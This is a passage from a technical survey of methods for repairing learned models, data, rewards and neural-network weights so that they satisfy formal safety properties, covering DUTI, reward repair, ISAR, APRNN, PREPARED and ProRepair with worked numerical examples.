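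The repair deletes 60 per cent of the forwarding traces and about 47 per cent of the traces for each of the two nodes. By comparison, the model repair for a limit of 40 attempts changed no probability by more than 0.045. The definition of data repair requires the smallest change that works but sets no absolute limit on its size. As a safeguard, the patent application describes allowing only a small correction at first and relaxing the limit if that fails.

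Rounding is also a problem here. A ratio of 0.00001 keeps one failed forward in 100,000, but only 600 are on record. The engineer can either keep one, which makes the forwarding probability about 0.9975, or delete them all. Deleting them all removes the failure transition from the model, although Ghosh and colleagues define their class of models as having a fixed set of transitions.

### When data repair works and model repair does not

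Data repair met the limit of 19 because it could change the probability of forwarding a message, which model repair held fixed. Model repair could have reached the same value with an additional unknown for forwarding, so data repair's success doesn't show that the fault was in the data.

Model repair can also succeed where dropping traces fails. Suppose a car passes two junctions in every trace and stops correctly at exactly one of them. If the car stops at the first junction in a share w of the remaining traces, the learned chain stops at the first with probability w, at the second with probability 1 − w, and at both with probability w(1 − w). This is never more than 0.25, so dropping whole traces can't satisfy a requirement that the car stop at both with probability at least 0.3. Model repair could set each stopping probability to 0.6 and reach 0.36. Reweighting traces also can't create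 a transition that no trace contains. For such cases, Ghosh and colleagues suggest similar formulations in which the repair adds or replaces records, but they don't work one out.

### Deleting records that are true

The main objection to data repair is that the records it changes may be accurate. If the radio links in the sensor network actually fail in 60 per cent of attempts, a link succeeds with probability 0.4 and needs 2.5 independent attempts on average, but the relearned model predicts one. The model checker would confirm that the relearned model meets the limit of 19 attempts, but the real network would exceed it.

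Ghosh and colleagues intend data repair for noisy data, to "identify and drop the corrupt data points". However, the optimisation selects records by their effect on whether the relearned model satisfies φ, without checking whether they are corrupt. Mei and Zhu describe an attacker who solves the same kind of problem to hide a real warming trend. Keeping the change to the data small doesn't prevent such misuse, because the attacker also wants a small change.

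The argument from corruption also requires that φ is already known to be true of the system. If an engineer has independent evidence that a device fails less than once in a thousand attempts, but a model learned from its log gives a failure rate of one in a hundred, then something is probably wrong with the log, and it is reasonable to suspect the records that a repair selects. But if the engineer only wants φ to be true, the violation may be the most important information in the data.

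The objection is weaker when the model prescribes behaviour, as the lane-changing controller does. Dropping traces in which a driver behaved badly doesn't misrepresent the world in that case. This applies only partly to the sensor network, because a node's software can control whether it ignores a message but not whether a radio link works.

### Trusted items

An engineer who doesn't know whether the records are true can check some of them. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses this idea in a method called DUTI, which applies to labeled records, such as loan applications marked "approve" or "reject". An expert verifies a small number of *trusted items*, too few to train a good model alone. DUTI then looks for the smallest change to the training labels that makes the retrained model classify the trusted items correctly. It uses the trusted items where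 data repair uses φ.

DUTI minimises the sum of the model's error on the trusted items, its error on the relabelled training data, and the size of the label changes multiplied by a number γ. It starts with γ just low enough for some label to change, halves γ repeatedly, and stops when the list of changed records is longer than the expert is willing to examine. The records that changed first go to the top of the list. The expert then reviews these suggestions and decides whether each label was wrong.

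Zhang and colleagues know of no public data set with documented labelling errors, so they simulate errors in three existing ones.

| Data | Training records | Trusted items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 40 | 96 |
| Incomes of US adults | 1,000 | 40 | 218 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 160 | 133 |

In all three cases, DUTI's list was more accurate overall than the lists from the methods it was compared with. For the digits, it proposed the right correction for more than half of the 133 wrong labels in fewer than 200 attempts. For the loans, a label counts as wrong if it disagrees with a classifier trained only on applicants over 25, and for the incomes, if it disagrees with one trained only on men. These definitions are meant to expose bias against young applicants and women, but they make the loan and income results depend on another learned model for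 the correct answers.

A model can also misclassify a trusted item when every training label is correct. Zhang and colleagues show three ways this can happen: the model is too simple for the true pattern, the trusted items lie in a region with little training data, or the model is so flexible that it fits noise. In each case, DUTI flags correctly labeled records. An expert who finds only correct labels among the flagged records should suspect the model or the coverage of the data. Violations of φ can have the same causes, so a violation does not prove that the data are corrupt.

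Zhang and colleagues suggest combining trusted items with the logical properties of Ghosh and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues' formulation already allows this, because the user can fix the weight of a reliable record at 1. Suppose that an engineer confirms that all ten recorded failures of the message sender happened. With those weights fixed, no repair exists, because dropping retries doesn't affect the probability of getting through before a failure, and dropping successes lowers it. The engineer should conclude that the device doesn't meet the requirement. If one of the ten were instead a logging error, dropping it would be enough to meet the requirement, and the repair would be justified.

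When there are too many records to check, a sample may be enough. If the sensor network's repair removes only corrupt data, no more than about one in 100,000 failed forwards is genuine. An engineer could test this by examining 20 failed forwards chosen at random. If the repair were right, the chance of finding even one genuine failure would be about 0.0002, so finding one would be strong evidence against the repair.

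### Learners with no formula for training

Data repair for Markov models depends on a formula that turns weighted data into parameters. Least squares has one too, which is why the lake example can be solved by hand. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two common kinds of classifier, don't, but Mei and Zhu show that a weaker condition is enough. If the training objective is convex (bowl-shaped) and meets some regularity conditions, its derivatives with respect to the parameters are zero at the optimum. Write this as F(D, Θ) = 0, for a learner without further constraints. Differentiating the equation gives

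∂Θ/∂D = −(∂F/∂Θ)⁻¹ ∂F/∂D,

which is how far the trained parameters move when the data change slightly. An optimiser can then take a small step in the data, train again and repeat. In one experiment, Mei and Zhu alter the word counts of 4,601 emails so that a spam filter ignores the word "credit". Their method achieves this with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the count of that word to zero in every email.

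This approach needs data that can change continuously, so Mei and Zhu leave changes to discrete labels for later work. DUTI handles discrete labels by letting a label belong partly to several classes, just as data repair uses fractional weights. But it has to retrain the model at every optimisation step. Zhang and colleagues report that one step can take minutes on a large data set, and that their program can handle training sets with thousands of records.

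Deep neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their training objective is not convex, and training stops at one of many low points. Which one depends on the random initial weights and the order of the records, so Θ* is not a function of D alone. The matrix ∂F/∂Θ may have no inverse, and for a network with a million weights it has 10¹² entries. A parametric model checker therefore can't express φ in terms of the data, so each candidate data set requires training a new network and verifying it separately.

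Several methods offer no guarantee and only estimate which training records are responsible for a failure. *Influence functions* use a derivative like the one above to predict, without retraining, how a small change to one record would affect a particular output. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a first-order approximation to a simplified DUTI and compare the two on 100 points from a sine curve. They turn one 24-point peak upside down and place three trusted items near one side of it. Influence functions flag only the points close to the trusted items and miss half of the errors, while DUTI flags points throughout the peak.

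Errors that act together are hard to trace one at a time. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) give the example of a classifier that mistakes a car for an animal because all five cars in its training data are labelled "animal". Correcting any one of those labels does not change the classification. Their program, Psi, therefore considers many alternative labellings of the whole training set. It scores each record by how often changing its label would change the faulty classification when the other labels are held at their alternative values. Psi reuses intermediate results from the original training run to avoid a full run for each labelling.

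Chakarov and colleagues put errors into 10 per cent of the training data and report that Psi finds a significant fraction of the systematic ones. Changing the labels of records with high scores steadily improved the classifier's results on separate validation data, but changing those with scores below 0.28 made the results worse. Psi works with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Its scores help engineers find errors, but correcting those errors doesn't prove that the retrained classifier satisfies a property, and neither does adding counterexamples to the training data. In both cases, a verifier has to prove the property for the retrained model.

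## Repairing a controller's reward function or policy

An MDP can have accurate transition probabilities and still lead to an unsafe controller, because the optimal policy also depends on the reward. If a route through an unsafe state earns more reward than the route around it, the optimal policy takes the unsafe route. Reward repair therefore keeps the transition probabilities and changes the reward until the optimal policy satisfies the safety property φ. If the controller is a neural network, a repair can also change the policy directly.

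### Learning a reward from an expert

Ghosh and colleagues infer the reward by *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. This method describes each state by a few numerical features, such as the lane a car is in, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. For a trajectory U, which is a sequence of states and actions, it sets

P(U) = (1/Z) · exp(total reward of U) · (product of the transition probabilities along U),

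where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two routes have the same transition probabilities and one earns 1 more in total, that route is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes takes a slightly worse route. Learning picks the weights that make the expert's recorded trajectories most probable.

Learning a reward from expert demonstrations does not take the property φ into account. An expert who never enters an unsafe state provides little evidence about the reward there, and many rewards may fit the same demonstration. The optimal policy for the learned reward can then do something the expert never would.

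### Reweighting the trajectories

For reward repair, Ghosh and colleagues state φ as a set of rules about single trajectories. The value φₗ(U) is 1 if trajectory U satisfies rule l and 0 if it violates the rule. They then look for a new distribution Q that gives violations little probability but stays close to P. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Each rule adds a penalty λₗ times the probability of violating it. The best trade-off is

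Q(U) = (1/Z′) · P(U) · exp(−Σₗ λₗ[1 − φₗ(U)]).

(The original problem also scales the penalties by a constant C, which this formula sets to 1.) Violating rule l multiplies a trajectory's weight by exp(−λₗ). Trajectories that satisfy every rule keep their weights, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same.

Suppose there is one rule and P gives violations a probability of 0.3. The probability falls to about 0.14 with λ = 1, 0.003 with λ = 5 and 0.00002 with λ = 10. No finite λ brings it to zero. To get below 0.001, λ must be at least about 6.1.

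Ghosh and colleagues use Q to estimate a new reward, and the controller follows the optimal policy for that reward rather than Q itself. This step can lose safety even if Q gives violations almost no probability. Suppose that one unsafe route earns a total reward of 2, that each of 1,000 safe routes earns 1, and that the environment is deterministic. The maximum-entropy model gives the unsafe route a probability of only 0.27 per cent because there are so many safe routes, but the optimal policy always takes the unsafe route because it earns the most.

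The new reward may also be unable to reproduce Q. If a safe and an unsafe route have the same feature totals, no choice of weights can give the safe one a higher reward. Also, if an action leads to a crash one time in ten, Q with a large λ gives that crash a probability near zero. A reward can discourage the controller from choosing the action, but it can't make the action more reliable.

The reweighting formula therefore does not prove that the repaired controller is safe. Proving safety requires running a model checker on the MDP under the new optimal policy.

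### The car and the van

The example in Ghosh and colleagues is the car that has to pass a van. States S0 to S4 lie along the right lane and S5 to S9 alongside them in the left lane. The car starts in S0 and has to reach S4. In S2 it hits the van, and S10 stands for leaving the road or not returning to the right lane in time. The expert drives forward to S1, changes to the left lane, passes the van and returns to the right lane from S8. From this one demonstration, inverse reinforcement learning produces the reward

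0.38 · (lane) + 0.29 · (distance from the nearest unsafe state) + 1.21 · (1 in S4, otherwise 0).

Under this reward, the optimal action in S1 is to drive forward into the van. The model lets the car continue from S2, so the straight route from S1 reaches the target in three moves, while the route around the van takes five. The target has by far the largest weight, and no feature directly penalises a collision.

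Here, Ghosh and colleagues look for the smallest change in the weights that gives Q(S1, left) > Q(S1, forward), instead of using the reweighting formula. In this constraint, Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is unrelated to the distribution Q(U). The solution raises the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39 and leaves the other two unchanged.

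The table gives the actions in the states where the policies differ. In S3, S6 and S7, all three drive forward.

| State | Expert | Learned reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | forward | left | left |
| S1 | left | forward | left |
| S8 | right | forward | right |

The repaired policy agrees with the expert in six of the seven states on the expert's route, up from four before the repair. This suggests that the original reward fit the demonstration poorly.

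However, the car never reaches S1 under the learned policy. It changes lane immediately and follows the route S0, S5, S6, S7, S8, S9, S4, which avoids the van. A model checker would have found that the car cannot hit the van from S0, so no repair would have been necessary. The repair matters only if the car can get into S1 another way, for example by starting there or by failing to complete its first lane change. To cover these cases, a specification has to require safety from S1 as well as from S0.

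The constraint also covers only one decision, and someone had to find the unsafe action before writing the constraint. A larger MDP might need many such constraints. Changing the reward can alter decisions that no constraint covers, as it did in S8. That change was harmless, but confirming this requires checking the whole policy.

### Learning from a safety controller

Recomputing the optimal policy after each reward change is easy with eleven states, but a neural network has to be retrained, and the original reward or data may no longer be available. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) assume access to neither. They pair the network with a *safety controller*, a program that uses a model of the system to predict whether an action leaves a safe way to continue, and substitutes another action if it doesn't.

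The safety controller is slow. In a driving simulation that needs a new action every 0.03 seconds, it takes 0.39 seconds on average to solve its planning problem, while the network takes 0.0003 seconds. Zhou and colleagues therefore use its interventions to train the network until it no longer needs them. Their simpler algorithm, *naive repair*, works as follows:

1. Run the network together with the safety controller and record every state and the action taken there.
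2. If the safety controller never intervened, stop.
3. Otherwise, train the network to reproduce all the actions recorded so far, and return to step 1.

A network that copies the safety controller may also copy its poor driving. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss of performance, but the bound grows with the square of the run's length if the safety controller intervenes repeatedly. For a run of 100 steps, the bound exceeds the highest possible cost once the chance of three or more interventions reaches 2 per cent. It therefore helps explain why performance might suffer, but can't be used to predict by how much.

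Their second algorithm, *minimally deviating repair*, starts from the result of naive repair. It shifts the recorded safe trajectories towards what the original network would have done, subject to the safety requirement, and trains the network on the shifted versions. It then runs naive repair again in case the network has become unsafe, and repeats the cycle until the deviation stops falling. The deviation is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new networks' actions, so it measures change in behaviour, not in the network's weights.

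The first experiment uses *mountain car*, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Zhou and colleagues add the requirement that the car's speed not exceed 0.02 at the top. With the original network, the car takes 83.8 steps on average and breaks this limit. It stays within the limit after either type of repair, taking 89.3 steps on average after naive repair and 84.9 after minimally deviating repair.

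In the second experiment, a car with a target speed of 8 m/s meets a patch of road with no friction on a roundabout. If it slides out of its lane, it has to return within five seconds.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from middle of lane (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
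| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

The original network stayed outside the lane after the skid, while both repaired networks returned to it without help. When Zhou and colleagues restored the friction, the naively repaired network briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, apparently because it had learned to steer inwards at that point. The other repaired network stayed in the lane.

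These results come only from simulation. Zhou and colleagues describe a network as safe "with high probability" when a set of runs needs no intervention, but each set has only 20 runs for the mountain car and 10 for the roundabout. A network that fails in 14 per cent of runs would pass a test of 20 about one time in twenty, and one that fails in 26 per cent would pass a test of 10 about as often.

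### Repairs that make a controller less safe

The naively repaired network had learned to handle the ice but drove worse on a dry road. Larger tests show the same problem. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, correct individual unsafe runs and then retrain the controller on the corrected runs. For each unsafe run, their program locates the period of the violation and tries to replace a section of the control signal that starts no later than the violation. It uses a genetic algorithm to search for replacements that satisfy the requirement by a wide margin while changing the signal as little as possible. The search returns several candidates that balance these two aims differently, and the program has to choose one.

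Lyu and colleagues compare three rules for this choice on six controllers. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated test runs that were safe.

| Controller | Original | Narrowest safe margin | Smallest change | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
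| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Each rule improved four controllers and made two worse, although some of the differences were only a few runs. Choosing the smallest change to the signal still lowered the safety rate of two controllers, by 2 and 4 percentage points. The corrected runs were safe, but retraining changes weights that the network uses in every situation, including those it had handled well.

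### Preserving what was already safe

In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) divide the possible starting states into small regions. For each region, they use a verifier, Verisig, to try to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in it. The repair should fix as many of the failing regions as possible, but every region that passed before the repair must still pass afterwards.

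Verisig is *sound but incomplete*, meaning that every region it passes is safe, but it may fail to pass some safe regions. Lu and colleagues therefore also run simulations from 100 random starting points in each region. This gives three groups: regions with a proof of success, those with no proof but no failure found, and those with at least one failure.

They state the requirements in *signal temporal logic*, which describes quantities that vary continuously. It gives each run a *robustness*, a number that is negative if the run violates the requirement and otherwise measures the margin by which the run satisfies it. In one experiment, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. If it comes as close as 13 metres and never goes beyond 40, the run's robustness is 3.

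The repair algorithm, ISAR, has these steps:

1. Verify every region and simulate the 100 starts in each. Put the verified regions on a protected list.
2. Choose the failing region with the highest average robustness, since it is probably the easiest to repair.
3. Make small random changes to the network's weights. Score each new version by the average robustness of the failed starts in the chosen region plus the average logarithm of the robustness of the protected starts.
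4. Keep a version if its score is higher, and occasionally if it is lower, but never if any protected start now fails. After a set number of attempts, go to the next step.
5. Move any regions that no longer contain a failed start to the protected list, and return to step 2. Stop when no failing regions remain or progress ends.
6. Verify every region again.

The logarithm in step 3 falls steeply as robustness approaches zero, which discourages changes that bring a protected start close to failure. The search sometimes accepts a lower score to help it escape local optima, but does so less often as it goes on. Lu and colleagues give the probability of accepting a change Δ in the score as exp(−Δ/τ), where τ sets how tolerant the search is. Δ is negative when the score falls, which makes this expression greater than 1, so an implementation needs the usual form, exp(Δ/τ).

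The search protects only the sampled starts, because running the verifier after each change would take too long. A protected region could therefore lose its proof, and only step 6 would reveal this. No protected region lost its proof in either experiment.

The second experiment uses mountain car again, this time with the requirement that the car reach the top within 110 seconds. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, an earlier paper on the same algorithm, give the number of regions in each group:

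| Controller | Proved safe | No failure found | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 |
| Repaired with ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Repaired without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
| Mountain car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Repaired with ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 |
| Repaired without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 |

ISAR repaired 730 of the vehicle's failing regions and 123 of the car's, and every verified region stayed verified. Without protection for verified regions, the same search left 9 of the vehicle's and 29 of the car's no longer verified.

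The number of verified regions rose by only 32, so at least 698 of the vehicle's 730 repaired regions have been checked only by simulation, without a proof. ISAR also tests each repaired region on the same 100 starting states it used to guide the repair, so the test is not independent. Even after the repair, the proofs cover less than 9 per cent of the vehicle's starting states.

The preservation guarantee doesn't initially cover regions in the middle group, which were safe in every simulation but which the verifier couldn't prove safe. This seems to have mattered for the car. Repairing 123 of its 523 failing regions should have left 400, but the table shows 410. No verified region was lost, so the other ten must come from the 11 regions in the middle group.

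Lu and colleagues also compare ISAR with other methods. Some retrain the network by reinforcement learning with robustness as the reward, replacing the original reward without trying to keep the change small. The best of these repaired 23.9 and 27.3 per cent of the car's failing regions, slightly more than ISAR's 23.5 per cent, but reportedly lost 89.1 per cent of the verified regions. The minimally deviating repair of Zhou and colleagues lost none of the vehicle's verified regions but 91.3 per cent of the car's. The car result is weak evidence about the method, because the planner that supplied its training examples had produced only two successful runs.

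Protection slows the search: ISAR took 26 minutes for the vehicle and 6 minutes for the car, compared with 27 and 15 seconds without protection. Verification takes far longer than the search. Each region takes an average of 6 minutes for the vehicle and 33 for the car, so one pass over all the regions needs about 200 hours of processor time for the vehicle and 490 for the car. ISAR needs two passes, although multiple processors can check regions in parallel.

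The search time grows with the square of the number of regions. Both experiments vary only two quantities in the starting state, so halving the width of the regions in each direction gives four times as many regions and up to 16 times the search time. With more quantities, the number of regions grows much faster. The networks are also very small, with about 1,200 parameters for the vehicle and 340 for the car. Randomly changing all the parameters at once is less likely to improve a larger network.

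## Repairing neural networks by solving for new weights

For networks larger than those ISAR repaired, researchers have returned to model repair, with the network's weights as the unknowns. The conditions on these unknowns can be linear for the most common kind of neural network if the repair is restricted in some ways, whereas for Markov chains they involved rational functions.

### Properties over a region of inputs

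A property of a neural network N usually consists of a region P of inputs and a set Q of permitted outputs. It holds if every input in P gives an output in Q. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, state the repair problem as follows:

- minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖
- subject to N(x; θ′) ∈ Q for every x in P.

Here θ is the list of the network's weights and biases, θ′ is the list after the repair, and ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the size of the change, measured, for example, by the sum of the absolute differences. A *pointwise* repair covers a finite list of inputs, and a *region-wise* repair covers every input in a continuous region. A *provable repair* method guarantees that any network it returns satisfies the property.

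The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

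One of its safety properties, Property 2, concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the system's own aircraft. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, state it in this form:

- P: the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.
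- Q: "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

More than 30 of the 45 networks violate this property.

For image classifiers, the usual property is *local robustness*. P contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Q contains the outputs in which the correct label has the highest score.

### How a fixed activation pattern makes the problem linear

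Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The most common activation function is *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. The *activation pattern* of an input is the list of units that are on. Inputs with the same pattern form a *linear region*, in which the network's output is a linear function of the input, because each unit either outputs z throughout the region or outputs 0 throughout it.

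The output can also be linear in the weights. If two successive layers had unknown weights, the output would contain products of unknowns, so Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, change the weights of only one layer at a time, along with the biases of that layer and later ones. They also require every unit to stay on or off as specified, which is a linear constraint because it only fixes the sign of each unit's sum.

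The result is a *linear programme*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. If the pattern is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard even when only one layer may change, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

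- h₁ = max(−x, 0)
- h₂ = max(x − 2, 0)
- h₃ = max(0.5x, 0)
- y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5.

Suppose first that y must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at the single input x = −1.5. Only the first unit is on there, with h₁ = 1.5, so y = 0.25, which is too high. Let the unknowns be the first unit's weight w (now −1), its bias b (now 0) and the output bias c (now −0.5). With the pattern fixed,

y = 0.5(−1.5w + b) + c = −0.75w + 0.5b + c.

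This has to fall by 0.15. If the repair minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, it changes only the unknown with the largest coefficient, so c goes from −0.5 to −0.65. The requirement then holds at x = −1.5, but y also falls by 0.15 at every other input. At x = −0.5, for example, it goes from −0.25 to −0.4.

### From one input to an interval

Now suppose that the same limits apply to every x from −1.5 to −0.5. The first unit is on at both ends of this interval. Its sum is linear in x, so it is on everywhere in between, and for the same reason the other two units are off throughout. The graph of y is therefore a straight line over the interval, and it is enough to impose the limits at the two ends:

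- −0.1 ≤ −0.75w + 0.5b + c ≤ 0.1
- −0.1 ≤ −0.25w + 0.5b + c ≤ 0.1.

The two outputs differ by 0.5|w| and may differ by at most 0.2, so w has to rise from −1 to at least −0.4. At w = −0.4, 0.5b + c must be exactly −0.2, and the smallest change that achieves this is raising c to −0.2. The outputs at the ends are then 0.1 and −0.1, and checking these two outputs proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

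Checking only the ends of an interval can miss a violation inside it. Tao and colleagues add a second requirement, that y lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. A repair that considers only the ends of the two intervals can lower the third unit's weight from 0.5 to about 0.367, which gives outputs of 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3. But the second unit switches on at x = 2, so the graph bends and peaks there at about 0.53, above the limit of 0.4.

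One remedy is to add x = 2 to the inputs to check. The graph is straight between neighbouring points, so conditions at 1.5, 2 and 3 cover the whole interval. The bend at x = 2 must stay there during the repair, which it does if only the output layer changes. The smallest repair of this kind lowers the output weights of the first and third units from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.6, and raises c to −0.2. The outputs at the three points are then 0.25, 0.4 and 0.2.

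Tao and colleagues instead remove the bend from the interval. They first change the hidden layer so that the second unit stays off until x = 3, and then repair the output layer using only the interval's endpoints. The output layer gets the same new values as in the repair above, but because the hidden layer also changes, the absolute changes add up to about 1.67, compared with 1.0 for that repair. Removing bends avoids the need to find them all, which soon becomes impractical in networks with more inputs and units.

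### PRDNN and APRNN

PRDNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2021, repairs a network without moving its bends, the places where units switch on or off. As Tao and colleagues describe it, PRDNN uses two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are on, while the other calculates the values. The repair changes one layer of the second copy, so the bends stay in place whichever layer changes. But the result is no longer an ordinary network, and a simple implementation doubles its size. PRDNN also lists the linear regions between the bends, which it can do efficiently only for two-dimensional slices of the input space, while ACAS Xu has five inputs.

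REASSURE, which Fu and Li published in 2022, adds a patch to the network for each faulty linear region. For a digit classifier with 89,610 parameters, each patch adds another 164,851. In one test with 500 faulty regions, a network grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

Tao and colleagues' program, APRNN, removes the bends while keeping the network's architecture. It changes the layers in stages until the activation pattern is the same at every corner of the input region, then enforces the property at those corners. They tested it in two ways on N₂,₉, an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters.

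The first repair covered 24 small boxes with known violations of five safety properties, and also required a single advisory throughout each box. It took 56 seconds. All 169,625 unsafe test points outside the boxes also became safe, but about 1.7 million of some 284 million previously safe test points (0.60 per cent) became unsafe. A repair with a proof for some boxes can therefore create violations elsewhere. These counts do not show that the network became less safe overall, because the two sets of points may not cover the input space equally densely.

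For the second repair, Tao and colleagues divided the entire valid input space into 27,600 pieces. The repair took 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties for every valid input.

APRNN can fail to find a repair that exists, because it chooses the activation pattern in advance. For example, suppose the small network's output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. On a straight line, the value at x = 3 is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed 0.45. A network with a bend between 2.5 and 3 can meet all three conditions, but APRNN finds it only if the chosen pattern puts a bend there.

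The number of corners is a more serious limit. A box with d varying inputs has 2ᵈ corners, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 65,536 for 16 inputs, and about 10²³⁶ if all 784 pixels of a small image of a digit can vary. Each corner needs its own conditions. If a layer has 100 units with 100 incoming weights each, the conditions that fix its pattern have about 10,000 coefficients per corner, or 655 million for a box with 16 varying inputs. Ma and colleagues report that one 16-dimensional repair with APRNN required solving a linear programme with more than a billion coefficients, which took over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

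A region in a high-dimensional space can have few corners if it isn't a box. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues used five foggy images of the digit 8, each rotated to seven angles. The seven versions of an image are the corners of a region that contains all their pixel-by-pixel blends. APRNN repaired the network for all five regions in 59 seconds. An image rotated to an angle between two of the seven is generally not a blend of them, so the proof doesn't cover it. In tests, though, the repaired network correctly classified about 99 per cent of the images when they were rotated in steps of one degree.

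### Bounds instead of corners

PREPARED, which Tao and Thakur presented in 2024, avoids using corners by calculating upper and lower bounds on the output as expressions in the unknown weights. Neural-network verification commonly uses similar bounds, but with the weights as known constants.

Suppose an input x lies between l and u, and its weight w is unknown. The product wx is at most the larger of lw and uw. The linear programme therefore includes another unknown v with the conditions v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw, so v is an upper bound on wx whether w is positive or negative. Two similar conditions give a lower bound. Adding the bounds for all of a unit's inputs, and its bias, gives bounds on the unit's sum z.

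For a ReLU unit, any number at least as large as both 0 and the upper bound on z is an upper bound on the unit's output. For the lower bound, PREPARED multiplies the lower bound on z by a fixed number between 0 and 1, which is safe because the output of ReLU is never below that fraction of z. PREPARED repeats this through the layers and requires the final output bounds to lie within Q. After the first edited layer, the bounds on the inputs are also unknown, so PREPARED keeps the weights of later layers constant and changes only their biases, which again avoids products of unknowns.

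For a layer with 16 inputs and 100 units, this takes four conditions per weight, or 6,400 in all, and no unit has to stay on or off. But the bounds can be loose. In the small network before repair, y lies between 0.25 and 0.5 when x is between 1.5 and 3. Over this interval, the second unit's output ranges from 0 to 1 and the third's from 0.75 to 1.5. Treating these outputs as independent gives bounds of −0.25 and 1 for y. Parameter lifting for Markov chains loses precision in the same way when it ignores that two states share an unknown. A repair based on such bounds has to fit the wider range into Q, so it may change the weights more than necessary, or fail even though a repair exists.

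Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 edition of an annual verification competition. In 423 problems, a network had to satisfy one property that it originally violated. PREPARED solved all of them, each within 45 seconds. Tao and Thakur also combined each of two earlier techniques with a verifier, and these methods solved 185 and 117 of the problems within ten minutes per problem. In another 66 problems, a network had to satisfy all its properties at once. PREPARED solved 62 of these, and the other two methods solved 45 and 48.

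### Correcting the early layers

PRDNN and APRNN mostly change the last few layers, because changing an earlier layer can switch units on or off in all the layers after it. These repairs often damage accuracy, and Ma and colleagues argue that changing the last layers is the reason. The early layers convert an input into a list of numbers called *features*, which the last layers use to choose a label, so a large change to the last layers affects the classification of every input. Ma and colleagues' program, ProRepair, leaves the last layers unchanged and corrects the features.

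For a region-wise property, it works as follows:

1. For each region, calculate bounds on the output and pick the input where they indicate the worst violation. If the network really violates the property there, keep that input as a counterexample.
2. For each counterexample, find a small box of features that the final layers provably map to permitted outputs. Start with a box around the present features and keep moving its centre in the direction that the bounds suggest, until they prove that the whole box is safe.
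3. Adjust the early layers by gradient descent to move each counterexample's features towards the centre of its box, until the network gives a permitted output for all of them.
4. Calculate the bounds again for every region. If they prove the property everywhere, return the network.
5. Otherwise, cut each region that still lacks a proof in half and repeat the process. Give up when there are more than 10,000 regions.

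The set of all features that lead to permitted outputs is called the *preimage* of those outputs. Computing it exactly is impractical for a large network, so step 2 is only a search for a box inside it. Step 3 moves the features towards the centre of the box rather than its edge. The distance to the edge shrinks to zero as the features approach it, so a correction aimed there could stall just outside the box.

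In the small network, every list of features within 0.05 of (1, 0, 0) in each coordinate gives an output between −0.1 and 0.1. The features are (1.5, 0, 0) at x = −1.5 and (0.5, 0, 0) at x = −0.5. Changing the first unit's weight to −0.4 and its bias to 0.6 moves the first feature to 1.2 at x = −1.5 and to 0.8 at x = −0.5. The outputs are then 0.1 and −0.1, as in the earlier repair, but the output layer is unchanged.

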